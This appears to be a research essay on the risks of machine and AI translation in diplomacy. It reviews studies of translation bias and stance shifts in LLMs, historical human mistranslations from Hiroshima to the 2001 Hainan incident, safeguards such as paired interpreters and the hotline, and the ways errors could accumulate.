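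The interpreters tended to use "should" and "need to", while GPT-4o relied more on "must" and on the passive voice. One interpretation begins "We need to enhance coordinated global COVID-19 response". GPT-4o's version begins "International joint prevention and control must be strengthened". GPT-4o's wording makes the obligation stronger but leaves out who is responsible, whereas the interpreter's "we" includes the speaker's own country.

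The researchers treat the interpreters' versions as better, but these were not always more faithful. Chinese sentences often have no subject, so the interpreter may have added an English "we". GPT-4o called vaccines "a powerful weapon", while the interpreter said "our powerful weapon", which the researchers praise for expressing solidarity. A court interpreter in Florida would have to leave out an "our" that the speaker had not said. Delegations can also give UN interpreters a prepared English text, so some of these choices may have been the government's.

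"Must" is harder to judge because Chinese speeches often use the word *yào*, which can mean "must", "should" or "need to" depending on context. If the speaker said *yào*, "must" is a defensible translation. But a system that always picks the strongest defensible reading will, over a hundred speeches, make a government sound more demanding than it meant to. A reviewer who checked the sentences one by one might find no errors, even though the distortion is systematic.

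GPT-4o also reduced 52.63 percent of culturally specific metaphors to their plain meaning, while the interpreters kept both the image and the meaning in 31.6 percent of cases. For example, an interpreter spoke of nations working together "like passengers in the same boat", and GPT-4o left out the boat. The percentages match 10 and 6 out of 19, so the researchers may have counted as few as 19 metaphors. In a sample that small, two or three different choices would noticeably change the result.

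GPT-4o's mostly literal style is consistent with the results of *ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in six languages on situations where ethical approaches to translation conflict. For example, one translator might soften an insult to keep the peace, while another might reproduce it exactly. By default, current models mostly represented the source text faithfully. This is reassuring for diplomacy, where a recipient usually needs to know how rude the original was. The models varied in how well they could follow a different approach on request, so a ministry that wanted gentler phrasing could not rely on getting it.

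### Press conferences

In *Convergences and Divergences between Automatic Assessment and Human Evaluation*, Jiang and Zhang (2024) compared GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft's translator on 6,878 remarks from Chinese foreign ministry press conferences. They gave GPT-3.5 a bare instruction to translate, an instruction with one example, or an instruction explaining that a Chinese official was answering foreign reporters about politics.

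Six translation students then scored 50 texts from each of the six sources (three versions of GPT-3.5 and three conventional systems) without knowing which source had produced each text. Human and automatic scores agreed fairly well on matters such as error rates. But the students' scores showed that better prompts improved GPT-3.5's translations, which the four automatic measures did not detect.

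The models are now obsolete, but the problem with the automatic scores remains. These scores compare a machine's output with the ministry's published English, which people translate and editors then polish, sometimes adjusting the content. A system that stays closer to what the official said in Chinese can therefore score lower. A foreign ministry that chooses its software by these scores could also miss the benefit of telling the model who is speaking to whom.

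Words about certainty matter at press conferences too, because "we know", "we believe" and "it appears" commit a government to different things. For *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025), Comstock, Sharma and Belov counted positive, negative and "epistemic" words (those expressing knowledge, belief or doubt) in transcripts of Russian presidents' press conferences at G8 and G20 summits from 2000 to 2015. They did this for the Russian text, the official English translation and Google Translate's version.

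Google Translate used a narrower range of words, while the human translators used a slightly wider range than the Russian original. If a speaker says "apparently", "presumably" and "as far as we know", and the software writes "probably" each time, the reader loses distinctions the speaker may have made deliberately. The human translators' added variety can also be a drawback, since a speaker may repeat a word on purpose.

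Both the human and the machine translations also made the restrained tone of the Russian transcripts more ordinary. The transcripts contained fewer emotive words than general Russian text, but the English versions used them about as often as general English text.

This evidence is thin. The corpus has at most about 12,000 Russian words, and the statistically significant result for epistemic words comes from a second experiment on three classic Russian novels. Google Translate is also a poor proxy for an LLM prompted to keep the speaker's level of certainty.

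### Some parties get worse translations

A translation system could also be less accurate for some political positions than for others. Lerner and Yvon (2025) tested for this in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*. They collected European Parliament speeches from 2009 to 2011 that exist in 21 languages, along with each speaker's party. They then had five open models translate the 2011 speeches from each language into every other, 420 directions in all, and scored the translations automatically.

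Scores are not comparable across languages such as Finnish and Spanish, so the researchers ranked the eight European parties by translation quality for each direction. The worst party got 0 points and the best got 7, and the researchers averaged each party's points over all directions. If a model had no consistent preference, every party would average about 3.5. Instead, the large parties of the left and right scored higher than outsider parties.

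Ranks show how consistent a difference is but not how big it is. If one party's translations always scored a tenth of a point below everyone else's, that party would still get 0 every time. So the finding is good evidence of a pattern, but we can't infer much from it about how much a reader would notice.

Lerner and Yvon (2026) looked for a cause in a follow-up, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, by measuring how predictable each party's texts are to a model. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/8 on average, the perplexity is 8. Less predictable texts tended to get worse translations.

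The researchers again ranked the results, this time for five party families in ten languages. Ranks run from 0 for the least predictable texts to 4 for the most predictable, and an unbiased model would give each family 2. The table shows the range across ten models, five trained only to predict text and five later trained to follow instructions.

| Party family | Score across the ten models |
|---|---|
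| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Socialist or other left | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.8 |

Unfamiliar wording seems to explain the models' poorer results for far-right parties at least as well as bias against those parties' views. In the European Parliament data, the Greens also got poor translations. In Portuguese parliamentary speeches, texts from the far-right party Chega were less predictable to the largest model than those from the Socialists (592 bits per text against 521), but texts from the conservative CDS (596) and the left-wing Livre (598) were slightly less predictable than Chega's.

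If that explanation is right, a government whose political vocabulary rarely appears in other people's writing might get worse translations than its rivals, even if no one intended it. The bias would also be hard to remove, because the instruction-trained models showed almost the same pattern as the models they came from. But all five pairs were small or medium-sized open models, and a larger model trained on more text may predict the language of more parties well.

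A translation that loses an idiom or sounds clumsy is worse but not necessarily slanted, because it may still make the speaker's position clear.

### Testing whether stance survives

Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, treat stance as something that translation should leave unchanged. They adapted two old statistical tests to detect when stance shifts in one direction, and checked them on translations they had deliberately distorted to different degrees. They then applied the tests to twelve multilingual models and found that none reliably preserved stance in all the language directions tested.

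One of the two is McNemar's test, which compares each passage with its own translation. Suppose 500 passages support a treaty and 500 oppose it. After translation, 40 of the supporting passages read as opposition and 20 of the opposing passages read as support.

| | Translation supports | Translation opposes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original supports** | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| **Original opposes** | 20 | 480 | 500 |
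| **Total** | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The test excludes the 940 passages that kept their stance. If errors were equally likely to go either way, the other 60 should split roughly evenly, like 60 coin tosses. The statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of changes one way and c is the number the other way. Here that is (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67. By chance, the value would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time and reach 6.67 about 1 percent of the time. The translations therefore probably lean against the treaty.

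An average quality score would miss this. If a judge gives 95 points to a translation with the right stance and 60 to one with the wrong stance, the average is (940 × 95 + 60 × 60) / 1,000 = 92.9, which looks excellent. A second system with 30 reversals in each direction also gets 92.9, although its errors do not lean either way. In practice the score might fall even less, because some measures barely penalise a reversed meaning.

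The other test, the two-proportion Z-test, compares only the totals. In this example, support falls from 50 percent to 48 percent, which gives a Z of about 0.9, well below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. The Z-test misses the shift because it treats the originals and translations as two unrelated groups, so it ignores that 940 passages stayed the same. It is more useful when nobody can match passages with their translations.

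McNemar's test detects whether a system's reversals go more often in one direction than the other, so a system can pass it and still be unsafe. With 300 reversals in each direction, the statistic is zero, although 600 of 1,000 readers would misunderstand a passage. Users therefore need the error rate as well.

The test also depends on correct stance labels in both languages. If a classifier labels text as opposition more readily in English than in French, a perfect translation from French will seem more opposed to the treaty than the original. Running the same test on good human translations would help show whether the shift came from the translation or the labels.

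The finding that none of twelve models was reliable may also sound worse than it is, because a model had to do well in every translation direction to count as reliable. Even a perfectly neutral model would have about a 40 percent chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The result is still good evidence against assuming that translation preserves stance. For a particular pair of governments, the useful figures would be the size and direction of the shift between their two languages.

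### Moral language in Polish

The best evidence on the other side comes from social media. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 English posts into Polish for about $200. People had already labelled the English posts for moral themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. Skórski trained classifiers to recognise these themes in each language and compared their performance.

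The English and Polish results differed by only 0.01 to 0.02 in AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random post with a given theme above a random post without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In a sample of about 200 posts from each of ten collections, 94.6 percent of translations had no detectable problem and 1.5 percent had real errors, such as reversed meanings or untranslated parts.

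This result is impressive for text full of slang, sarcasm and swearing, and the model is much newer than GPT-4o. The result shows that a current LLM can preserve quite subtle content on a large scale. But a version of Claude Sonnet also graded the sample, so both the translator and the judge may have missed some errors, though a person checked the scores.

The moral theme labels also don't record stance. "Stand with our troops" and "Our troops deserve no loyalty" are both about loyalty, so a translation could turn one into the other without changing the label. A classifier trained on Polish translations can adapt to any consistent pattern in them. If Claude had made every post slightly angrier, the classifier could have learned to recognise care and fairness in slightly angrier Polish. The study therefore gives good reason to expect that topics and values survive translation, but it could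 not have detected the kind of consistent shift that McNemar's test is meant to detect.

### When the AI also edits

People often ask a chatbot to edit a message as well as translate it, for example to make it more polite. There is some evidence that AI editing shifts opinions. In *How AI editing of posts can shift collective opinion on social networks*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had several families of LLMs edit posts on contested topics. The edits nudged the posts towards gun control and away from atheism. They also found that Grok's explanations of posts on X leaned against abortion, and traced this to specific design choices.

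They combined these measurements with a mathematical model of how opinions spread. A simpler, invented model shows why a small shift can grow. Suppose everyone's opinion on an issue starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an AI editor raises every post by one point. Each person's new opinion is 20 percent their original view and 80 percent the average of the posts they read.

After one round, the average opinion is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 51 = 50.8. People now write posts at 50.8, the editor raises them to 51.8, and the readers move again. The average stops rising at 54, because 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 55 = 54. Repeated one-point edits have moved the average opinion by four points, though nobody has read a post that looked seriously altered. If people held on to their original views more firmly, the effect would be smaller.

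These results come from editing, where the models were supposed to change the wording. A translator is supposed to keep the meaning, and the models' literal translations at the UN suggest that they handle the two tasks differently. Combining the tasks is dangerous because, if an official asks for a translation that is also "more diplomatic", the recipient cannot tell which concessions came from the official and which from the software.

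### Opinions about Taiwan are not translations

Some well-known evidence of political bias comes from models' answers to questions, not from their translations. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Chinese and in English. Ko reports that 15 of the 17 were inconsistent between the two languages, but at least four were fully consistent in the detailed results, so the true number is at most 13. GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions in both languages, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten in both.

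Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged the island's sovereignty and self-government. The score therefore measures how closely a model's answers match one side's position in the dispute, not whether the model would accurately translate a statement by either side. A model could answer that Taiwan is part of China and still correctly translate a Taiwanese minister who says the opposite, just as a human interpreter can translate views they don't share.

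Ten questions are also very few. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English, which Ko takes as a sign of deliberate propaganda aimed at English speakers. Even if the one it passed in English was among those five, its results differed between the languages on only four questions. The probability that all four would favor the same language by chance is 12.5 percent, so the gap could easily be luck.

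A model's political bias could affect its translations. It might refuse to translate a statement it was trained to avoid, or replace "the government of Taiwan" with "the Taiwan authorities". To test this, researchers would need to have the model translate real statements from Beijing and Taipei, then ask bilingual readers whether the translations changed either side's claims.

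## Human mistranslation in past crises and the safeguards states built

Some of the famous mistranslations from international crises were better than their reputation, and in one case a loose translation helped both governments. People often cite these stories as proof that one wrong word can cause a disaster.

### "Mokusatsu"

On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded Japan's unconditional surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if it refused. Two days later a reporter asked the Japanese prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, what he thought of it. His reported answer included the word *mokusatsu*, written with the characters for "silence" and "kill".

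American radio monitors picked up a Japanese news agency's transmission of the answer. Their translation appears in the State Department's *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki*. In it, Suzuki calls the declaration a rehash with no important value and says "there is no other recourse but to ignore it entirely" and fight on. Other versions also circulated.

| Source of the English | Wording |
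|---|---|
| US radio monitors | "ignore it entirely" |
| Domei, the Japanese news agency | "ignores" |
| A version that the US war secretary apparently saw | "unworthy of public notice" |
| Kazuo Kawai, a historian writing in 1950 | "withhold comment" |

The United States destroyed Hiroshima nine days after Suzuki spoke. Kawai argued that Suzuki had never meant to reject the declaration and that the translation "ignore" had led to the bombing. *Mokusatsu*, a 1968 article for linguists at the US National Security Agency, repeats the story and says the unknown translator did a "horrible disservice" to readers who knew no Japanese.

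*Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations* (Naimushin, 2021) argues that there was no mistranslation, and most modern historians agree. The best evidence is the rest of the answer, which promised to keep fighting, something a government that wants time to think does not usually do. Translators on both sides of the war also chose "ignore", although they may have used the same dictionary. The NSA article cites a dictionary in which the word can also mean to "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity". Naimushin found that this sense first appeared in the 1954 edition, so a translator in 1945 could not have looked it up there.

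Naimushin's case is weaker on the testimony of Domei's translator, Saiji Hasegawa, who remembered Suzuki saying "no comment". He later said that he should have used those words, but that nobody in Japan knew the expression at the time. Naimushin takes "the expression" to mean *mokusatsu*, but Hasegawa more likely meant the English phrase "no comment". Suzuki may therefore have said something milder than Domei transmitted, but nobody can now check the source text, as with the Kansas trooper's laptop.

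A milder answer would probably not have saved Hiroshima. The Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* reproduces the order to drop the first atomic bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. The army issued it three days before Suzuki spoke, whereas the NSA article places the decision after his answer. President Truman could still have cancelled the attack if Japan had accepted the terms, but Japan would not have accepted them by replying "no comment".

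Any ambiguity may have been useful to Suzuki. The army wanted him to reject the declaration outright, while his foreign minister still hoped the Soviet Union would mediate. A dismissive word that fell short of a formal refusal could satisfy the army without quite ruling out mediation.

The NSA article advises translators to tell the reader when a word has two plausible meanings, which is still good advice. Its hypothetical example is a report that a Cuban farmer "placed a bomb" near the US naval base at Guantanamo, when the Spanish could equally mean that he installed a pump. A commander who receives only the first version would not know that the Spanish was ambiguous.

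### "We will bury you"

On 18 November 1956, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western ambassadors at a reception in Moscow, *"My vas pokhoronim"*. The usual English translation, "We will bury you", is literally correct, but many Americans took it as a nuclear threat. Khrushchev was probably alluding to the Marxist idea that the working class will be capitalism's gravedigger. Some translators have since suggested "We shall be present at your funeral".

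The rest of the speech supports the milder reading. In Time's *We Will Bury You!*, the sentence before "We will bury you" is "Whether you like it or not, history is on our side." According to a 1956 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, Khrushchev also endorsed peaceful coexistence in the speech and said only a madman would reject it.

Relations were already very bad. Soviet troops had just crushed an uprising in Hungary, and Time reports that the ambassadors of twelve NATO countries had walked out on Khrushchev the day before, when he called Britain, France and Israel bandits. The translated phrase damaged his image for years, but it is hard to name a Western decision that a gentler translation would have changed.

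In June 1959 Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, a former US ambassador to Moscow, that he had meant the phrase only in a historical sense. According to the State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, he also said that day that one bomb would be enough for Bonn and three to five would knock out France, England, Spain and Italy. Americans may have misread the phrase, but they were right that he was willing to make nuclear threats.

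When Khrushchev visited the United States that September, a journalist in Washington asked him about the phrase. He replied that his life would be too short to bury all of them, as Brownstein recounts in *This week in Club history*. The mayor of Los Angeles also brought it up, and Khrushchev abandoned his prepared speech to answer him. His interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that Khrushchev began quoting proverbs in Ukrainian, a language Sukhodrev did not speak.

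Translating the line as "We will outlive you" would have made the doctrine clearer but lost some of the menace. GPT-4o might have produced something similar, since it often reduced metaphors in UN speeches to their plain meaning. The literal translation with a short note about Marx would have kept both the meaning and the tone.

### "Very sorry" in 2001

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter jet over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members and demanded a *daoqian*, a formal apology that admits fault. The United States refused because it did not accept that its crew had done anything wrong.

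On 11 April the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, gave the Chinese foreign minister a letter in English in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and Wang's family, and "very sorry" that the aircraft had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. Chinese official media translated the phrase as *shenbiao qianyi*, which can express either deep regret or a deep apology. China released the crew the next day. The Chinese government told its public that the Americans had apologised, which the American government denied to its own public.

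In English, "sorry" can express sympathy without admitting guilt, as in "I'm sorry for your loss". Chinese normally uses different words for sympathy and apology, so a translator has to choose. *Wanxi*, which expresses regret at a misfortune, would have been defensible for the pilot's death but would not have satisfied Beijing. Beijing wanted *daoqian*, an apology that admits guilt, which the Americans would have rejected. The phrase between these two in meaning suited both governments.

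This is the best example here of a translation that helped to end a crisis, though it may not have been decisive, because both governments also had strong reasons to protect their trade and avoid a long confrontation. They might have found other wording. But an AI intermediary that required the ambiguity to be resolved could have made agreement harder. A checking tool that flagged a mismatch between "sorry" and *qianyi* might have been technically correct but unhelpful.

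### A warning that Marco Rubio did not hear

On 24 January 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke by telephone with the new US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. In the Chinese government's account, Wang told Rubio *hao zi wei zhi*. English-language reports translated the phrase as "act accordingly" or "conduct yourself well". Many commentators took it as a warning, because a teacher might say it to a pupil who had misbehaved. It can also be ordinary advice to take care of oneself.

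The American account of the call did not mention the phrase. Rubio later said he had not heard such a warning, at least from the interpreter, and complained that China published different things in Chinese and English. The interpreter may have softened the phrase, or Rubio may have heard a bland English version and not taken it as a warning. Wang may also have said something milder, and his ministry may have sharpened it in the published account. Without a recording of the call, outsiders cannot tell which happened.

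The difference may have suited Beijing, because Chinese readers saw their minister lecture an American known for his hostility to China, while the call itself apparently passed without a quarrel. There is no sign that the phrase changed either government's policy.

Published accounts of such conversations are not transcripts. Bell (2022), in *'Translators and traitors'*, warns that the Chinese foreign ministry's English versions are often translations of an edited paraphrase of what an official said. Comparing the two published texts can therefore show how the ministry addresses different readers, but not what the interpreter said on the telephone.

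### China's official English versions

Mokry's *What's Lost in Translation* provides the most systematic evidence on human translation in diplomacy. She compared selected passages from 91 Chinese foreign-policy speeches and documents from 2013 to 2019 with the government's own English versions. More than half of the 91 contained at least one difference, and she sorted the differences into three grades.

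| Grade | Chinese text in Mokry's translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: the meaning stays the same | "international situation" | "world" |
| Degree: the same idea, but stronger or weaker | "push forward the establishment of a community" | "build a community" |
| Substantive: the meaning changes significantly | the UN is at the core of the "current global governance system" | the UN is at the core of the "global governance system" |

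Almost half of the documents had at least one difference of degree or substance. Mokry judged that 91 percent of the substantive differences changed the intentions that China signalled, and that 68 percent of the differences of degree did too.

In 70 percent of the substantive cases, the Chinese text signalled more ambitions that conflict with existing international rules than the English did. For example, the Chinese text of the report to the Communist Party's 2017 congress describes an intention to accelerate the transformation of global governance, while in the official English, China has only encouraged its evolution. The English version of a 2016 speech by President Xi Jinping omitted the Chinese text's detailed description of problems in the international environment.

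This is a systematic distortion by this report's definition, and humans produced it. Slips probably don't account for most of it, because the ministry selects its translators strictly and one of them has written that they weigh every word repeatedly. Mokry leaves the motive open. The government may have wanted to reassure foreigners, or its editors may have cut details they thought foreign readers would not need.

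Her grades involve a good deal of judgement. She counts dropping "current" as substantive, presumably because the word hints that the UN's central role might not last, but many readers would miss that hint. In the example of a difference in degree, "build" could easily be the stronger commitment, since a government can push something forward without completing it. Another grader of the same passages might have reached different percentages.

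Mokry also ran the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL. Both revealed all the differences of degree, and 94.7 and 97.4 percent of the substantive ones. Those percentages match 36 and 37 out of 38, so her findings on direction probably rest on a few dozen passages. The one difference both tools missed was in a 2019 policy paper. Its English version calls China a "country" that had suffered humiliation, while the Chinese uses *daguo*. Mokry translates this as "great power", but it can also mean a large country.

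This result is useful because readers who don't know Chinese can easily use machine translation to check the English version a sender provides. But Mokry already knew where the differences were. Such a reader would also see many harmless differences in wording and would have to guess which ones mattered.

### Misreading "no first use"

China has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. In the 2000s, some American analysts suspected that China had secretly changed this policy. Chatham House, a British research institute, attributes the suspicion partly to poor translation and partly to analysts who treated unreliable news stories as official positions.

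A textbook for China's missile forces discusses "lowering the nuclear deterrence threshold". Some readers thought this meant using nuclear weapons sooner. Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on China's nuclear policy, has argued that it means making deterrent threats sooner, which would leave the policy on first use unchanged. Readers cannot tell from the English alone which meaning is right, and a better translation system might produce the same phrase.

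Analysts also had reasons for doubt unrelated to translation, since no outsider can verify a promise about what a government would do in a war. The misreadings probably strengthened existing suspicions more than they created them. Machine translation would now let analysts read far more Chinese material, but they would still have to judge whether a textbook or a news story represents government policy.

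### Why the famous cases are poor statistics

People remember these episodes because they coincided with dramatic events. As with the police and asylum cases, nobody counted the translations that went well, so there is no human error rate to compare with a machine's. Records of some serious errors may also still be in closed archives.

In *Misinterpretation of Diplomatic Language and Conflict Escalation* (2026), Najjar, Al Khawly and colleagues study four crises, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Iraq War of 2003, and conclude that misread language contributed to escalation in all of them. But they chose these crises partly because language had contributed to escalation, so this result was almost guaranteed. A fairer test would also include crises that did not escalate and check whether they had fewer mistranslations.

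Najjar and colleagues also overstate the role of translation in the Cuban missile crisis. They suggest that President Kennedy's "quarantine" sounded less restrained in Russian because the available words were closer to "blockade". But Khrushchev understood the distinction and rejected it, writing to Kennedy on 24 October that the president was declaring an ultimatum, not a quarantine. They also credit interpreters with an important part in Robert Kennedy's secret meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, but Dobrynin spoke English and the two men met alone.

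To prove that a translation caused a decision, one must know what the decision-maker read and what they would have done with a better version. The dated order provides some of this evidence for Hiroshima, which is more than most cases offer. Politicians may prefer blaming a translator to defending a decision. Naimushin thinks this helped the *mokusatsu* story survive, because the story presents a political refusal as a linguistic accident.

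A mistranslation can matter without causing a crisis. CSIS's *Translation Matters* examines a 2020 US State Department paper on China and argues that one translated phrase critically affected its conclusions. Xi spoke of winning *youshi*, which usually means "advantage", but the English version had China gaining "the dominant position". The article recommends that experts routinely consult each other about such phrases. This would take little effort, and a wrong translation could misdirect long-term policy.

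### An interpreter for each side

At formal meetings, each government normally brings its own interpreter, who translates its words into the other side's language. The other interpreter listens and can object to mistakes. This protects against errors or deliberate changes by a single interpreter whom only one side can check. It also gives each government a witness who understood both languages.

A leader's interpreter is often also an aide. The Eisenhower Library's copy of the Soviet delegation list for the 1959 Camp David talks describes Oleg Troyanovsky as both Khrushchev's assistant and his interpreter. Such an aide knows what his leader is likely to mean, which helps him translate vague remarks, but he also has a reason to soften the leader's blunders.

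Leaders do not always use the safeguard. When Richard Nixon first met Leonid Brezhnev privately in Moscow in May 1972, the only interpreter was Sukhodrev, who worked for the Soviet side. No American in the room could have noticed if he had misled Nixon. Sukhodrev was widely admired, and there is no evidence that he did so.

Listeners can also be confused even when both interpreters are faithful. Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China’s translated foreign affairs discourse* notes that the Chinese interpreter at tense 2021 talks in Alaska kept closely to official jargon. An American interpreter might have found nothing to correct, although the American officials may not have known what the jargon implied.

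Government staff can make basic translation mistakes too. In 2009 Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, gave her Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, a button that should have said "reset" in Russian but said "overcharge". Lavrov could read both languages and pointed out the error at once. Chatham House suggests testing important texts on native speakers before using them. It also suggests that after a meeting each side write down what it thinks they decided and compare the two accounts. This can reveal a misunderstanding that both interpreters missed, as long as the comparison does not depend on the same translation.

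### Text on the hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took many hours to arrive. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* explains that the two governments responded by agreeing in June 1963 to set up a direct link. It began operating that August with teletype machines, which print text sent over a cable. The original hotline did not carry speech, although films usually show it as a red telephone.

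Each government sends written messages in its own language, and the receiving government translates them. On a telephone call, an interpreter would have to choose words in seconds, and the leaders could react to a tone of voice or a slip. With text, the recipient has the exact original and can ask several specialists about a difficult word. The sender's translators also cannot soften or sharpen the message. The disadvantage is that the sender never sees the translation on which the other leader acts.

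The procedure proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened action, including military action, if Israel did not stop fighting within hours. Richard Helms, then the director of the CIA, later recalled that the US ambassador to Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, checked the Russian text and confirmed that "military" was the correct translation. President Johnson then moved a fleet closer to Syria, knowing that the threat was in the original Russian.

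The form of address caused a smaller misunderstanding in the same exchange. By Thompson's account, American operators asked Moscow how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin". Johnson's message used that greeting, and the Soviets wondered whether he was making fun of them. The greeting was correct Russian usage but sounded odd coming from an American president.

People can also distort a correctly translated message later. In the English text of a message that Miller quotes, Kosygin wrote that Soviet action "may bring us into a clash" and that the result would be catastrophic. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary at the time, recalled it as, in effect, "if you want war, you will get war". His version turns a possible clash into a certain one and sounds much more like a dare. Historians can compare his memory with the text because the hotline preserved it.

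The link has since moved to satellite, fax and email. Its language procedure protects against mistranslation, but it does not ensure that users are sincere or stop them from sending threats. Miller notes that the United States used the link in 1971 to put pressure on Moscow, and that President Carter said he had used it for the toughest message of his time in office.

### Treaties with more than one original

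Governments have months to agree on the wording of a treaty, so they can approve a text in each language and make each one an original, which is impossible in a fast crisis. Lawyers call these the authentic texts. Neither side then has to rely on an unofficial translation of what it signed.

When a treaty has two original versions, they may differ. In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic, and the treaty stated that the two versions agreed perfectly. The Amharic version said the Ethiopian emperor could use Italy's services when dealing with other powers, but the Italian version said he consented to use them, and Italy claimed that this made Ethiopia its protectorate. The dispute helped lead to a war, which Italy lost in 1896. Historians disagree about whether the Italians created the difference deliberately. Italy already wanted an empire in the region,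 so better wording might have removed its excuse without preventing the war.

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, now gives a procedure for such differences.

1. Every authentic text has equal authority, unless the treaty or the parties choose one that prevails if they differ. A translation that the parties have not made authentic does not have this status.
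2. The reader presumes that the terms mean the same thing in every authentic text.
3. If a comparison shows a difference, the reader first applies the ordinary rules of interpretation, which look at context, purpose and, if necessary, the drafting history.
4. If the difference remains and no text prevails, the reader adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

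The International Court of Justice used this rule in 2001 to decide whether its temporary measures were binding. Two years earlier, it had told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while it considered Germany's case, but Arizona executed him. The English text of the court's statute refers to temporary measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, but the French text uses *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The judges decided that the measures were binding, because the court could not do its job if a country could ignore them and make the final judgment pointless.

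The procedure needs either a judge or two governments willing to accept an answer. It took two years in that case, so it would be of little use to a naval commander with a 06:00 deadline.

Choosing one language version of a treaty to prevail does not always remove ambiguity. Japan and South Korea signed their 1965 treaty on basic relations in Japanese, Korean and English, and agreed that the English would prevail. The English text confirms that the treaties by which Japan took over Korea are "already null and void". South Korea takes this to mean that they were never valid, while Japan takes it to mean that they were no longer valid by 1965. A translator who replaced "already" with "always" or "now" would make the sentence clearer but reopen a dispute that the negotiators had left unsettled in order to sign.

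## Whether an AI intermediary could distort messages between states

The hotline and the custom of bringing two interpreters protect against mistranslation because each government has someone who can read the other's language. An AI intermediary could make that person seem unnecessary. No publicly known crisis began with an AI system mistranslating a private message between governments, so the danger is still hypothetical. The argument for taking it seriously has four steps:

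1. Translation systems make critical errors in diplomatic and military messages.
2. The errors read fluently, so the wording does not put the reader on guard.
3. Nobody who could notice the error checks the translation.
4. The recipient acts on the message before anyone corrects it.

A mistranslation does serious harm only if all four are true of the same message.

### How well each step holds up

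AI systems do make errors when translating diplomatic and political text. GPT-4o made obligations in UN speeches sound stronger, and NHK's subtitles used the Chinese name for islands that Japan controls. But those texts were public, and GPT-4o is an old model. No one has published an error rate for confidential notes, and the best current models may make very few critical errors in widely used languages.

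Most remaining errors read fluently, but a fluent message may still be hard to believe. If a navy has demanded a withdrawal all week and then seems to ask the other side's ships to stay, the recipient will probably ask for clarification. An error that fits the recipient's expectations is more dangerous. For example, a government that expects threats is unlikely to question "will" where the sender wrote "may".

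The weakest part of the argument is the claim that nobody checks the translation. Foreign ministries employ linguists, who would study a president's hotline message word by word. But a coastguard officer on a night shift, or an agency that handles hundreds of routine notices, may have only the software. Better software could make checking rarer, because people tend to stop looking for errors after months without finding one.

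Most diplomacy also moves slowly enough for errors to be caught. Talks about fishing quotas can last for months, and someone will usually notice a wrong word when a reply makes no sense. This protection is much weaker when a message sets a deadline in hours, as Kosygin's did in 1967, or when ships and aircraft are already close to each other.

### Four routes to a distorted message

The four steps describe a single bad translation, but an AI intermediary could distort messages in other ways too.

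| Route | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated error | The system mistranslates one message | "06:00" becomes "16:00" once |
| Systematic distortion | The system's errors lean in one direction | "Should" becomes "must" in message after message |
| Repeated processing | Details disappear as systems retranslate or summarise a message | A summary leaves out the condition after "unless" |
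| Tampering | Someone who controls the system changes messages on purpose | The system softens every warning about one island |

### How isolated errors add up

Suppose a system makes a critical error in 1 percent of messages, and errors in different messages are independent. The chance that 200 messages contain no critical error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the chance of at least one is about 87 percent.

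The 1 percent is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Critical errors per message | Chance of at least one in 20 messages | Chance of at least one in 200 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% |

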